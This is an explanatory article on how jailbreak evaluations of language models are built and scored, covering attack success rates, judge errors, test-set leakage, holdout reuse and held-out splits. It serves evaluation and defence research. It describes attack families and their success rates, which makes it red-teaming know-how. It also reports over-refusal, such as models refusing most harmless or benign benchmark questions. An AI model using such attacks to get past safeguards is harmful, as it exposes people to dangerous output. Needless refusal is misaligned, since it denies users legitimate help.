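# Held-Out and Regularly Updated Jailbreak Evaluations: Measuring Robustness on Prompts a Model Has Not Seen

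## What a jailbreak evaluation measures

A large language model is the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers train these models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help building a weapon, and many add filters that stop harmful answers before they reach the user. A jailbreak is a prompt written to get past these safeguards. A jailbreak evaluation sends a system a set of these prompts and counts how often the system produces answers that its safeguards should have prevented.

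Developers consult the resulting score before they release a model, and researchers use it to compare defences. Both want to know how the system will respond to prompts written after the test. The score can mislead them if the system was developed using the test prompts, since a model can learn to refuse particular prompts without becoming much harder to jailbreak in general. The two main remedies are to hold prompts out, keeping them out of training, tuning and the choice between candidate models, or to replace them periodically with new ones.

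### The parts of an evaluation

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, ran on eight models whose weights anyone can download. The test starts with 264 seed prompts, or plain harmful requests, 24 for each of eleven categories of harm such as violent crime, hate and privacy. The testers first send each seed to the model unaltered. They then rework it with a known attack, for example by setting it inside a role-play or encoding the text, and send the resulting attack prompt to the same model. A judge, in this case a group of language models, decides whether each answer is harmful. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attack prompts that draw a harmful answer. Across the eight models, the plain seeds drew harmful answers 11.08% of the time and the attack prompts 18.65%,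 a difference that MLCommons calls the resilience gap.

*Jailbreak Distillation* (Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues, 2025) represents a benchmark as a list of pairs, each consisting of a seed, which states the original aim, and an attack prompt. The model receives the attack prompt, and the judge receives the seed and the model's answer. The judge can therefore compare the answer with the original aim, however heavily the attack prompt disguises it.

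Much of the field takes its seeds from three public collections. Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, released AdvBench, which holds 500 harmful strings for a model to reproduce and 500 harmful instructions for it to follow. Other groups built their own test setups, and Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, counted at least nine that differed from one another. They also found that the permitted answer length, which nobody had standardised, could change the ASR by up to 30%. They offered HarmBench as a common standard, with 510 harmful behaviours, 110 of which involve an image. It sets aside 100 behaviours for tuning and 410 for testing. Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues (2024), in *JailbreakBench*, released 100 harmful requests, 100 harmless ones on the same topics, and an archive of attack prompts.

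Public release suited this stage of research because anyone could rerun a result and finally compare attacks on the same requests. Chao and colleagues also argued that most attack code was already public, and that developers could train models on the archive to make them more resistant. However, training on test prompts also spoils them as a test.

### From a count to a score

The arithmetic is simple:

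ASR = successes / prompts

Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 12 of 100 attack prompts, for an ASR of 12%. Another 100 prompts from the same source would give a somewhat different count, and a 95% confidence interval reflects that variation. If evaluators repeated the evaluation many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate. The textbook method calculates the interval as p ± 1.96 × √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the observed share and n is the number of prompts. Here it gives 5.6% to 18.4%.

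That method breaks down exactly where a well-defended system should score. With no successes at all the square root is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point and suggests certainty. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval, among others, for test sets below a few hundred items. *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), which uses it for the same reason, gives it in this form, with z = 1.96:

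(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 12 successes in 100 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 7.0% to 19.8%. For no successes in 100, it runs from 0 to 3.7%, and for no successes in 20, it reaches 16.1%. Finding no successes on a short test is therefore weak evidence of robustness. The choice of formula also matters. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on evaluations of 15 to 100 items and found that Wilson intervals contained the true value 95.3% of the time, compared with 83.7% for a standard t interval.

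All these formulas assume that each prompt is drawn independently. Jailbreak tests usually violate this assumption because testers make many attack prompts from each seed, and a seed that gets past the safeguards in one disguise may well get past them in another. In *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms*, a study of models playing games, trials also shared their starting material, and intervals that accounted for this were typically about four times as wide. The MLCommons figures also rest on few seeds. Its 1.56% rate for plain requests about violent crime represents three harmful answers out of 192, from 24 seeds tested on eight systems.

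The judge also makes errors, which such an interval does not cover. The crudest judges search the answer for stock refusal phrases. When Chao and colleagues compared six judges with the majority view of three experts on 300 answers, phrase-matching agreed with the experts 56% of the time, compared with 90.7% for the best language model. Even if a judge detects refusals correctly, an answer that does not refuse may be harmless. In one experiment in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026), a classifier labelled only 62% of the answers that did not refuse an unsafe prompt as harmful.

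Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how these errors move the score. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and FPR the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Then, on average:

ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When Maple and colleagues checked the MLCommons judge against human labels, it passed 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe answers as harmful. At those error rates, a system that never gave a harmful answer would still score 37.9%, about twice the 18.65% that the benchmark reports. So the judge must have flagged safe answers less often in the full run than in the human-labelled sample, which came from only 15 seeds. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the absolute rates as precise and use them mainly to rank systems.

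### A claim about prompts nobody has written yet

A jailbreak evaluation may test 264 requests, but the reader of the score wants to know what will happen when other people, with other requests, try to get past the safeguards. Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to a medical trial, where the survival of the enrolled patients matters because it is evidence about patients in general. In their terms, the ASR estimates the success rate across a whole population of harmful requests under stated conditions of attack, though many studies never specify the population.

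In February 2026, NIST, the US standards agency, made a similar distinction for AI tests of all kinds. Its *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* separates benchmark accuracy, performance on the fixed questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, performance on the wider set of similar questions. The uncertainty interval for generalized accuracy is wider because it also accounts for chance in which questions were included in the test. One model can therefore clearly outperform another on the fixed questions without the data showing which is better on the wider set. Claims about robustness to jailbreaks nearly always concern performance on the wider set.

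Choosing test prompts is then a sampling problem, and it is hard because no list exists of the jailbreaks people will attempt. MLCommons started with about 12,000 practice prompts and kept those that at least two of twelve systems had answered unsafely. Within each category, it ranked these by how many systems had answered safely, took the top 75, and had two reviewers pick 24 that were short, clear and easy to rework. For each attack, it used the settings that had worked best on three trial models. These choices are sensible for a test meant to tell systems apart, but they mean that 18.65% does not estimate the share of real jailbreak attempts that succeed. A larger set built the same way would not estimate it either.

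Some test sets even include requests that aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten requests about political activities that one widely cited study had treated as forbidden. They judged that answering one would clearly break the developer's policy, answering two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline.

### Average success and the best possible attack

An attack success rate (ASR) is an average over the attacks the testers included, so it depends on the mix. In the MLCommons test, role-play and template attacks succeeded 35.7% of the time, while encoding tricks, direct instructions to override the rules, and small changes to the text each succeeded between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. A larger share of role-play attacks would have raised the ASR for the same systems.

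A determined attacker will look for the attack that works best. Chao and colleagues ran four attacks against Llama-2, an open model from Meta, using 100 harmful requests. A hand-written template never succeeded, nor did an attack in which a second language model rewords the request. A gradient-based search succeeded on 3% of requests, and an attack based on random search succeeded on 90%. The average of the four is about 23%, which is not close to any of the individual results, and an evaluator who had run only the first three would have called the model almost immune.

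A measured success rate gives only a lower bound on what the best attack could achieve. Chao and colleagues make this point about attack prompts that testers carry over from an undefended model to a defended one without adapting them to the defence. In earlier work, *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) set up cases in which they knew that a successful input existed, and the best text attacks of the time failed to find it. Attacks have improved since, but a low success rate can still result from a weak search rather than a strong defence.

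Repeated tries alone widen the gap between the two quantities, so an ASR is hard to interpret without the number of tries. If a prompt succeeds with probability p on one try, it succeeds at least once in k tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. At p = 1%, that probability reaches 98% after 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 160 undisguised requests on a small version of Llama-2. An earlier study had reported a 31% success rate for that model on a single try. With 50 tries per request, at a setting that makes the answers highly varied, at least one try succeeded for 83% of the requests.

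Held-out prompts make estimates of average robustness more accurate by preventing a developer's familiarity with the test from inflating the score. Measuring worst-case robustness still requires searching for the best attack on the particular system.

### What "unseen" can mean

Test data are in-distribution when the same process could have produced both them and the training data, even if every test prompt is new. They are out-of-distribution (OOD) when they come from a different source, attack family or period. A model's performance can differ sharply between the two. *The Scales of Justitia* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of safety evaluation, gives the example of ToxicChat, a collection of real queries to chatbots. Earlier detectors of harmful text had mostly learned from social media, and models trained on the existing collections did poorly on ToxicChat.

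A prompt can be unseen in several respects, and a test may be new in one of them and entirely familiar in the others.

| What is new | Example | What may still be familiar |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A paraphrase of a known attack prompt | The request and the attack |
| Seed request | A new harmful request in a known template | The template |
| Dataset | Prompts from another research team | Requests that the team borrowed from older sets |
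| Attack family | Encoding, for a system that has trained only on role-play | The requests |
| Harm category | Privacy, for a filter that has trained on violence and weapons | The attack |
| Period | Prompts from the months after training ended | Old attacks that people still use |

The dataset row needs some caution because a new dataset can reuse old requests. When JailbreakBench was released in 2024, 18% of its harmful requests came from AdvBench and 27% from HarmBench and a related competition, so almost half would have been familiar to a model trained on those older sources. Attack family and harm category can vary independently, which is why Maple and colleagues classify hazards and attacks separately. The same attack can be used with any kind of harmful request, so a tester can hold out a family of attacks, a category of harm, or both.

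### The model, the guard and the whole system

A model's safeguards may include its own training to refuse and a separate guard model that screens the prompt or the answer and can block it. According to Anthropic, as quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the guards for Fable 5 are separate AI systems that check for misuse. When one of them detects a request about, say, cybersecurity, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead of Fable. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two successor products as the same model, except that Fable has classifiers on top.

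Testing refusals requires an answer and a judge. Testing a guard on its own requires neither, because the guard only has to sort prompts into harmful and harmless, and the tester compares its verdicts with labels. The results are two error rates, for the harmful prompts that it lets through and for the harmless ones that it stops. A harmful prompt that gets past the guard still has to get past the model. If the guard screens only prompts, then:

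ASR of the system = share of attack prompts the guard misses × share of those that draw a harmful answer

If a guard misses 10% of attack prompts and the model behind it gives harmful answers to 20% of those, the system's attack success rate (ASR) is 2%. The 20% must be measured on the prompts the guard missed, because they may be harder or easier for the model than the rest. A test set that is new to the model can also be one the guard has already seen, if the developer trained the guard later or on different data.

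### Why harmless prompts belong in the test

A system that refuses everything has an ASR of zero, but Maple and colleagues call such a system "vacuously safe." Llama-2 resisted three of the four attacks well, but it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests in JailbreakBench. Vicuna, which the same attacks broke easily, refused 9%. Llama-2's apparent strength was probably due partly to a general tendency to refuse requests, including harmless ones.

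Testers therefore also send harmless prompts, and the useful ones look dangerous. XSTest, a commonly used set, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble unsafe requests and 200 unsafe ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) measures needless refusals and harmful answers together across several such sets, because either figure alone is incomplete. For example, a test with only harmful requests would have made R2D, a rival training method evaluated in *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026), look successful. R2D refused a high share of those requests, but it often caused many more refusals of harmless ones.

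Guards also risk refusing benign requests. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (2026) reported that after its release, Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions that the testing company Vals AI used to measure ability. The model refused about 35% of another test, which consisted of long practical tasks. In its documentation for the later Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports both how the model handles harmful requests and how often it refuses benign ones.

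The harmless prompts need to be held out, just as the attacks do. A developer who has tuned a system on XSTest's 250 safe prompts can show a low rate of needless refusals on that set, but that rate is weak evidence of how the system will respond when a nurse or security engineer asks a new question that sounds alarming but is legitimate.

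## How a public test set loses its value

A test prompt stops being representative of future prompts once it, or a close copy, has influenced the system being tested. Leakage is any way this happens. Cheating is one cause, but most leakage doesn't require intent, and the developer may not know about it.

### Web text

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text, in a stage called pretraining. Much of that text comes from the web, where public benchmarks are also posted. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) covers 31 benchmark papers from the two years after ChatGPT's launch, on jailbreaks, prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads) and hallucination (invented facts). Of these papers, 87% had a public code repository, as did 75% of those on jailbreaks. Some repositories displayed successful jailbreak answers with no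 warning or limit on access. A crawler that copies such a page adds the test to the training data, even if nobody at the company has heard of the benchmark.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026), a paper about tests of ability, argues that easy items leak most because hard ones usually come from specialists and circulate less. By the same logic, an old and famous jailbreak is more likely to be in the training data than one a few researchers wrote last month.

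Pretraining on leaked jailbreaks could raise or lower a model's attack success rate. A model that has read a harmful request followed by a refusal may learn to refuse it, but one that has read a successful jailbreak may learn to comply. The effect is less obvious than with a maths test, where reading the answers usually helps.

Even careful developers can let test items into their training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched the published training data of Olmo 3, an open model. They found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the Olmo team reports results. The team had filtered its data for copies of test items, and has since fixed the mistake. Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders can rarely check it for test items.

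### Rewordings and synthetic data

Filters mostly match strings of text, so a reworded copy gets through. Spiesberger and colleagues call a training item a semantic duplicate if it is worded differently from a test item but teaches enough to solve it. The Olmo data contained at least one semantic duplicate for 76% of the problems in the programming test CodeForces and for every problem in MBPP, another programming test. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the confirmed duplicates. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) lists other material that remains after exact copies are removed, such as discussions of the questions, fragments of solutions, and synthetic data.

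In safety work, synthetic data is a likely way for a public test set to contaminate training data. Developers want far more attack prompts than people have written, so they use software or a language model to generate variations, and a public collection is the obvious starting point. If that collection is also the test set, the training data will contain many close variants of the test prompts, even if none matches exactly. This can also happen unintentionally, since the engineer who assembles the final data may not know what a borrowed dataset was made from.

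Training on copies of some test items can also raise scores on items that were not copied. Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half of MuSR, a reasoning test. Accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on that half and by about as much on the other. It did not rise on a related test, but this is a weak comparison because Olmo 3 scores close to chance there. The spillover was smaller on ZebraLogic, where training on exact copies of half the items added 11.5 points on that half and 6.5 on the other. Training on text that resembled MuSR items without duplicating them barely changed the score. The experiments covered reasoning and programming, and refusals may behave differently. Still, a test builder who publishes half of a jailbreak set should not assume that scores on the hidden half will be unaffected.

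Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which members of the public put questions to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from 0% to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of questions, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Most of these researchers worked at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard, but the result fits the MuSR experiment well.

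### Safety training on public attacks

Developers also deliberately train models to refuse public attack prompts. This is ordinary safety work, and it makes test results misleading only if developers then test the models on prompts from the same source.

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) shows how to avoid this problem. The researchers built between 830 and 1,330 training examples from HarmBench, making several jailbreaks from each harmful instruction. They also used HarmBench and a set of harmless requests to choose between models. For the results they reported, they measured attack success rate on two other datasets, ClearHarm and the human-labelled jailbreak attempts in WildGuardTest.

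A more common precaution is to check for overlap between training and test prompts. *HARC* (2026), which proposes a training method against jailbreaks, confirmed that one of its training sets contained no prompts from the four attack sets used for testing. Another set in the comparison, PKU-SafeRLHF, shared topics with the attack benchmarks but no exact prompts. The MuSR result suggests that shared topics may be harmless. Reworded copies of test prompts would probably be harmful, and a search for exact matches cannot distinguish them from prompts that only share a topic.

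### A public judge

Like the prompts, the judge can leak. A developer who tunes a model until a public judge no longer flags its answers may have taught it to meet that judge's criteria. If the judge searches for stock refusal phrases, a model could lower its ASR just by opening every answer with an apology.

*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (McGregor, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which the developer puts the judge inside the system and blocks every answer it flags, so the system gets a perfect safety score. Suppose the underlying model gives harmful answers to 30% of attack prompts and the judge misses 16.4% of harmful answers, the rate Maple and colleagues found for the MLCommons judge. If the judge gives the same verdict on each answer when filtering and when scoring, the measured ASR is zero, but users still receive harmful answers to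 0.30 × 0.164 = 4.9% of the attack prompts.

The same classifier can innocently end up as both a defence and a benchmark's judge, because it is useful for both jobs. A company that picks a popular guard model may not know that a benchmark uses it as a judge. *SoK* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey with its own experiments, used the public classifier LlamaGuard both as one of the five defences it tested and as one of its judges. It also used a second judge and had human reviewers settle disagreements, which limits the damage.

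### What leakage does to the score

Suppose a share c of the test prompts has leaked, and the system now resists those prompts better than the others. The score is then a weighted average:

observed ASR = c × ASR on seen prompts + (1 − c) × ASR on unseen prompts

If a system has seen 80% of the test prompts (c = 0.8), and attacks succeed on 1% of the seen prompts and 30% of the unseen ones, its measured ASR is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 30% = 6.8%. On new prompts of the same kind, its ASR is 30%. A second system that has seen none of the test prompts and has a true ASR of 15% would score 15%. It would rank behind the first system, even though attacks using new prompts succeed against it half as often.

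Running more prompts does not help if the same share of them has leaked. The confidence interval simply closes in on 6.8%.

Readers could calculate the ASR on unseen prompts from the overall score if they knew c and the ASR on seen prompts, but they usually know neither. For example, if attacks succeed on 1% of seen prompts, an overall ASR of 6.8% implies an ASR on unseen prompts of 6.8% if none of the test has leaked, 12.6% if half has, and 30% if four-fifths has. The formula is also a simplification, because it treats every prompt as either seen or unseen, and a reworded copy is somewhere in between. A later section takes up the empirical question of how much less robust models are on new prompts.

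### Choosing the best of twenty versions

A developer can get a misleading score by choosing the model version that does best on the test set, even without training on the test prompts. Suppose a team has twenty versions of a model, each with a true ASR of 10%, and runs each on 100 prompts. The results will vary around 10% by chance, with a standard deviation of √(0.1 × 0.9 / 100), or 3 percentage points. If the runs are independent, the lowest of the twenty results will be about 5% on average. If the team releases that version and reports its score, the reported ASR will be about half the true rate, although the version is no better than the other nineteen.

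An ordinary confidence interval does not correct for this selection, because it ignores the nineteen versions that were not selected. In about 38% of such comparisons, the selected version has four or fewer successful attacks in 100. The 95% Wilson interval for four in 100 runs from 1.6% to 9.8%, which excludes the true rate of 10%. A 95% interval should exclude the true rate only about 5% of the time.

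The effect is a little smaller in practice than in the example. Versions of one model tend to fail on the same prompts, so their scores on the same test are correlated and the lowest is less extreme. Real versions also differ in quality, so picking the lowest ASR tends to pick a better one, but its score will still be too low on average. Running only the chosen version on fresh prompts corrects this.

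Chatbot Arena provides a real case, although its leaderboard measures how much people like a model's answers, not how well it resists jailbreaks. Singh and colleagues counted 27 versions that Meta tested there privately in the weeks before it released Llama 4. The Arena did not require developers to publish every result. To see how much this could matter, the researchers entered two identical copies of one Cohere model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies is well within the margins of error, which is why a developer should not be able to keep the higher score and drop the lower. The researchers' simulations of larger contests are less useful because the paper gives a gain of about 100 points for ten versions in one place and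 about 50 points for twenty in another.

### Reusing a hidden test set

Keeping the prompts secret does not fully solve this, because information about them also leaks through the scores. A developer submits a version, sees the score, changes something and submits again. After enough rounds, the system may fit those particular prompts even though nobody at the company has read them. This is called overfitting to the holdout (the data kept back for testing).

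Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, proposed a way to ration the information. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, stands between the developer and the holdout. In terms of a jailbreak test, it works like this:

1. The developer has a practice set and can do anything with it. Only the algorithm can read the holdout.
2. The developer submits a version, and the algorithm works out its ASR on both sets.
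3. If the two figures differ by less than a small threshold, such as one percentage point plus some random noise, the algorithm returns the practice figure. The developer learns only that the two are close.
4. If they differ by more, the algorithm returns the holdout figure with noise added, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget is gone, it stops answering.

The number of questions a reusable holdout can answer grows exponentially with its size, as long as few of those questions reveal overfitting. *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of overfitting-revealing questions it can handle grows only with the square of its size.

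The guarantee holds only if nobody can reach the holdout except through the algorithm, and if the holdout consists of independent draws from the population that the score is supposed to describe. Jailbreak prompts made from a few hundred seeds are not independent, and nobody can draw a sample of future jailbreaks. The guarantee also requires about 1.1 million held-out prompts for 20 submissions, a permitted error of 10 percentage points, 95% confidence and a budget of one, using the constants in the published proof. This is a worst-case figure, and the method may well work with far fewer, but it offers no formal assurance at the size of actual jailbreak tests.

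Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, addressed the narrower problem of a competition leaderboard. Under their rule, the leaderboard publishes a new score only if a team's entry beats that team's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise, it repeats the old score. A developer therefore cannot learn from small fluctuations, which would cause most of the overfitting.

The Ladder paper tests its rule by trying to cheat the leaderboard. The attack was to submit sets of random guesses at 4,000 hidden labels, keep the sets that scored slightly better than chance, and combine them by majority vote. A standard leaderboard, like those run by the competition company Kaggle, scored the combination much better than chance. On 8,000 other labels, the combination was right about half the time, as expected from guessing. The Ladder's score stayed within the error that chance alone would produce.

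With k submissions and n test items, the Ladder's error is at most on the order of (log k / n)^(1/3), whereas the error on an ordinary leaderboard can grow as √(k/n). The improvement is large when there are thousands of submissions. But for 20 submissions to a test of 264 prompts, the Ladder's bound is 22 percentage points before any constant factor, which is more than the ASR that MLCommons reported. Blum and Hardt also prove that no leaderboard can avoid an error on the order of √(log k / n), even if the teams fix all their entries in advance, so the Ladder limits the harm from repeated feedback but cannot remove the bias from picking the best of 20 submissions.

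Like Thresholdout, the Ladder assumes independent test items. If each team has its own ladder, the method also assumes that each team has only one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the amount of test data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds.

A more basic difference is that a Kaggle competition lets everyone download the questions and keeps only the answers secret. A jailbreak test has to keep the questions secret, because everyone knows the right answer is not to help. But a company that runs its own model receives those questions whenever someone tests it, and limiting the scores doesn't prevent that.

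However, repeated use does not always ruin a test set. Blum and Hardt reran a Kaggle contest with 200 teams and 1,785 usable submissions and found little overfitting under either kind of leaderboard. They suggest that a team is in effect already following the Ladder's rule if it only checks whether its latest entry clearly beats its previous best.

### Repairing a known jailbreak

Developers can reasonably object that training a model to resist a jailbreak someone has found makes the model safer, and ask why this should count as contamination.

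The repair is a real improvement, and it would be absurd to leave a known jailbreak open to protect a test. But the old prompts are no longer a sample of the attacks that might work. They now test whether the repair holds, and a low ASR on them is little evidence of robustness to other attacks.

Such training may also make models more robust in general, and Xu and colleagues have some evidence for this. They trained two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, directly on HarmBench and ran 13 attacks before and after. The average ASR on HarmBench fell by 27.9 percentage points, to 32.1%. It fell by 26.1 points on new harmful goals filtered to have little in common with HarmBench, suggesting that nearly all of the benefit carried over.

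The experiment used new goals but the same 13 attacks, so it cannot show whether the training helps against a new kind of attack. The published results also seem to contain a mistake. The 13 figures for the retrained Mistral on HarmBench are identical to the 13 for the retrained Qwen on the new goals, which is hardly possible unless someone copied a column. The close match between 27.9 and 26.1 is therefore weak evidence.

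The apparent mistake does not affect the results for Qwen on HarmBench, which differ greatly from one attack to another. After the training, the success rate of an attack that mutates ready-made templates fell from 87.5% to 6.0%. The success rate rose from 14% to 38% for an encoding attack, and from 52% to 64% for an attack in which a language model invents its own strategies. A developer who reported only the template attack would give the misleading impression that the training had made the model much more robust overall.

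A fix for a jailbreak can also be superficial. Maple and colleagues note that some developers may train a system to recognise the features of a jailbreak and reject the prompt even when the request inside it is benign. A model that refuses every role-play prompt will score very well on a test of role-play jailbreaks. Testers can detect this by putting harmless requests, such as one for a bread recipe, into the same jailbreak format.

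The old prompts are still worth running after each change to a model, much as software engineers rerun the test for a bug they have already fixed. If the ASR on them rises, the earlier fix no longer fully works. If a model still fails on many prompts that its developer trained it on, that is a bad sign even if the prompts have leaked.

### Rating the benchmarks

People who rely on a benchmark can rarely see how much of it has leaked, but they can ask what its builders have done to prevent leaks. McGregor and colleagues published BenchRisk, a rating system, in October 2025 to score benchmarks on such precautions. They worked through 26 popular benchmarks and collected 57 failure modes, ways a benchmark could mislead someone making a real decision. They also listed 196 mitigations, steps that make a failure less likely or less serious.

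Each failure mode has a severity between 0 and 1, which the researchers set by judgement, and a likelihood that starts at 1. The risk is the product of the two. Each mitigation removes a fixed fraction of the likelihood, the severity or both, and mitigations multiply, so two that each halve the likelihood leave a quarter of it. The benchmark earns points for the reduction:

points = risk before mitigation − risk after mitigation

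BenchRisk adds up the points in each of five areas and rescales each total to run from 0 to 100, where 100 means the builders have dealt with every known risk. Longevity, or whether a benchmark keeps its value over time, is the area that matters most here.

One longevity failure is that developers can run the test as often as they like, which makes it easy to choose the best of many model versions. BenchRisk gives this failure a severity of 0.8 and a starting likelihood of 1, so the initial risk is 0.8. AILuminate, MLCommons' general safety benchmark, restricts on-demand testing, which BenchRisk estimates cuts the likelihood by 0.7, to 0.3. The remaining risk is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24, so AILuminate gets 0.8 − 0.24 = 0.56 points, which McGregor and colleagues round to 0.6. WinoGrande, a common-sense test that anyone can download and run, gets none.

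AILuminate scored 75 for longevity, and the private version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles used in competitions, scored 52. The other 24 benchmarks scored 28 or lower, and six of them scored zero. McGregor and colleagues do not blame carelessness for the low scores, since most of these benchmarks came from academic researchers, whose conferences strongly encourage them to publish their data so that others can repeat the work.

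The exact scores deserve some scepticism. Five of the researchers separately rated one benchmark, a test of social bias called BBQ. All five agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations, and one or two dissented on each of the other 79. Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.53, usually described as moderate. Nobody ran the same check on the other 25 benchmarks. BenchRisk also relies on the builders' unverified accounts of what they have done.

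The top score needs particular care because at least one of the researchers helped build AILuminate. The list of failure modes began with problems that the team behind AILuminate's predecessor had noticed in their own work, and the researchers acknowledge that this may favour the benchmarks they examined first. The 26 benchmarks also don't include AdvBench, HarmBench or JailbreakBench, although all three are free to download and would presumably score badly on longevity. Still, the gap between the top two and the rest is too wide for disagreements of this size to explain.

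It is also unclear how well a longevity score predicts a benchmark's useful life. McGregor and colleagues could compare only seven benchmarks on how quickly models caught up with humans, which they say is too few to draw conclusions. Models took longer to catch up on the private ARC-AGI set than on the others. But four years of competitions added up to about 10,000 runs on that set, and the organisers, who never released the puzzles, now think competitors have overfitted to it.

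## Choosing what to hold out: prompts, datasets, attack families or later months

The result of a held-out test depends on which prompts are kept out of training. If the training data contain forty versions of one role-play template, testing on a forty-first shows little about how a system handles unfamiliar attacks. Holding out every role-play prompt makes the test much harder, and the same system can score nearly perfectly on the first test and poorly on the second.

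Most of the evidence on what to hold out comes from guard models and other small classifiers, because comparing ways of splitting the data means retraining the system for each split. This takes minutes for a small classifier but isn't feasible for a large chatbot. The figures below therefore mostly measure how well a filter separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and are only indirect evidence about a model's own refusals. Many of the datasets also mix jailbreaks with prompt injections.

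| What the tester holds out | What a good score supports | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Random prompts | The system handles more prompts from the same collections | New requests, templates and sources |
| Seeds and templates | It handles new requests and wordings in familiar kinds of attack | Prompts that other people collected in other ways |
| A whole dataset | It handles a source it has never met | Attack families missing from every dataset |
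| An attack family | It handles at least one kind of attack missing from its training | Other families, including any that nobody has invented yet |
| Later months | It handles what people tried after its training ended | The next change in what people try |

The first four rows are ordered roughly from the weakest test to the strongest. Later months are last because that split comes closest to testing how a system will handle future prompts, which is the question that matters. It is not always the hardest test, since people keep using old jailbreaks for a long time.

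### Random prompts

The simplest method is to shuffle the prompts and set some aside for testing. Cross-validation is more thorough. In five-fold cross-validation, the tester divides the data into five parts and tests on each part in turn after training on the other four. Both methods can mislead when many prompts share a template.

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a small language model to classify prompts as malicious or benign, using a dataset of 5,441 synthetic prompts in 16 categories. When tested on a random tenth of the training pool, the classifier got every prompt right in all three runs. However, 70.1% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. With that much overlap, a perfect score doesn't show whether a classifier is good at detecting malicious prompts or has memorised the templates.

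The easiest improvement is to keep everything made from one seed or template on the same side of the split. Akhi's main test used documents, attack lines and harmless instructions that all differed from those in training.

The opposite mistake is to vary the disguises but not the request. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), which compares jailbreak detectors on twelve attack families, found that the published prompts for one family all shared the same request, so a detector could have caught the whole family by recognising it. The researchers therefore built 850 new prompts, each with a different request, and also ran the requests without the attack text. Comparing the two sets shows whether a detector is responding to the disguise or to the harmful request.

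### Leaving out a whole dataset

Each public dataset has its own style. One consists of emails, another of one-line requests, and a third of attempts to make a chatbot reveal a password. If every dataset contributes to both training and testing, a classifier can do well by learning these styles.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the effect with a method called leave-one-dataset-out. Fomin collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47% of them malicious. The classifier was a probe, a small statistical model that reads the internal activity of a language model as it processes a prompt and scores how likely the prompt is to be malicious. The test works as follows:

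1. Merge two datasets that have the same format and purpose, which leaves 17.
2. Set one dataset aside, such as 10,000 ordinary emails from the archive of the energy company Enron, and train a probe on the other 16.
3. Use that probe to score every prompt in the omitted dataset.
4. Repeat with a new probe and a different omitted dataset until all 17 have served as the test.
5. Pool the scores. Each prompt now has a score from a probe that has seen nothing from its source.

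Fomin reports the result as an AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the classifier scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

Probes on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, had an AUC of 0.996 in five-fold cross-validation and 0.912 when whole datasets were left out. This means they put a pair of prompts in the wrong order 0.4% of the time in the first test and 8.8% of the time in the second. Six of the datasets have official test splits, and on those the AUC was 0.997. These splits are held out in the sense that their prompts are separate from the training prompts, but the prompts come from the same source and were no harder for the probes than those in cross-validation.

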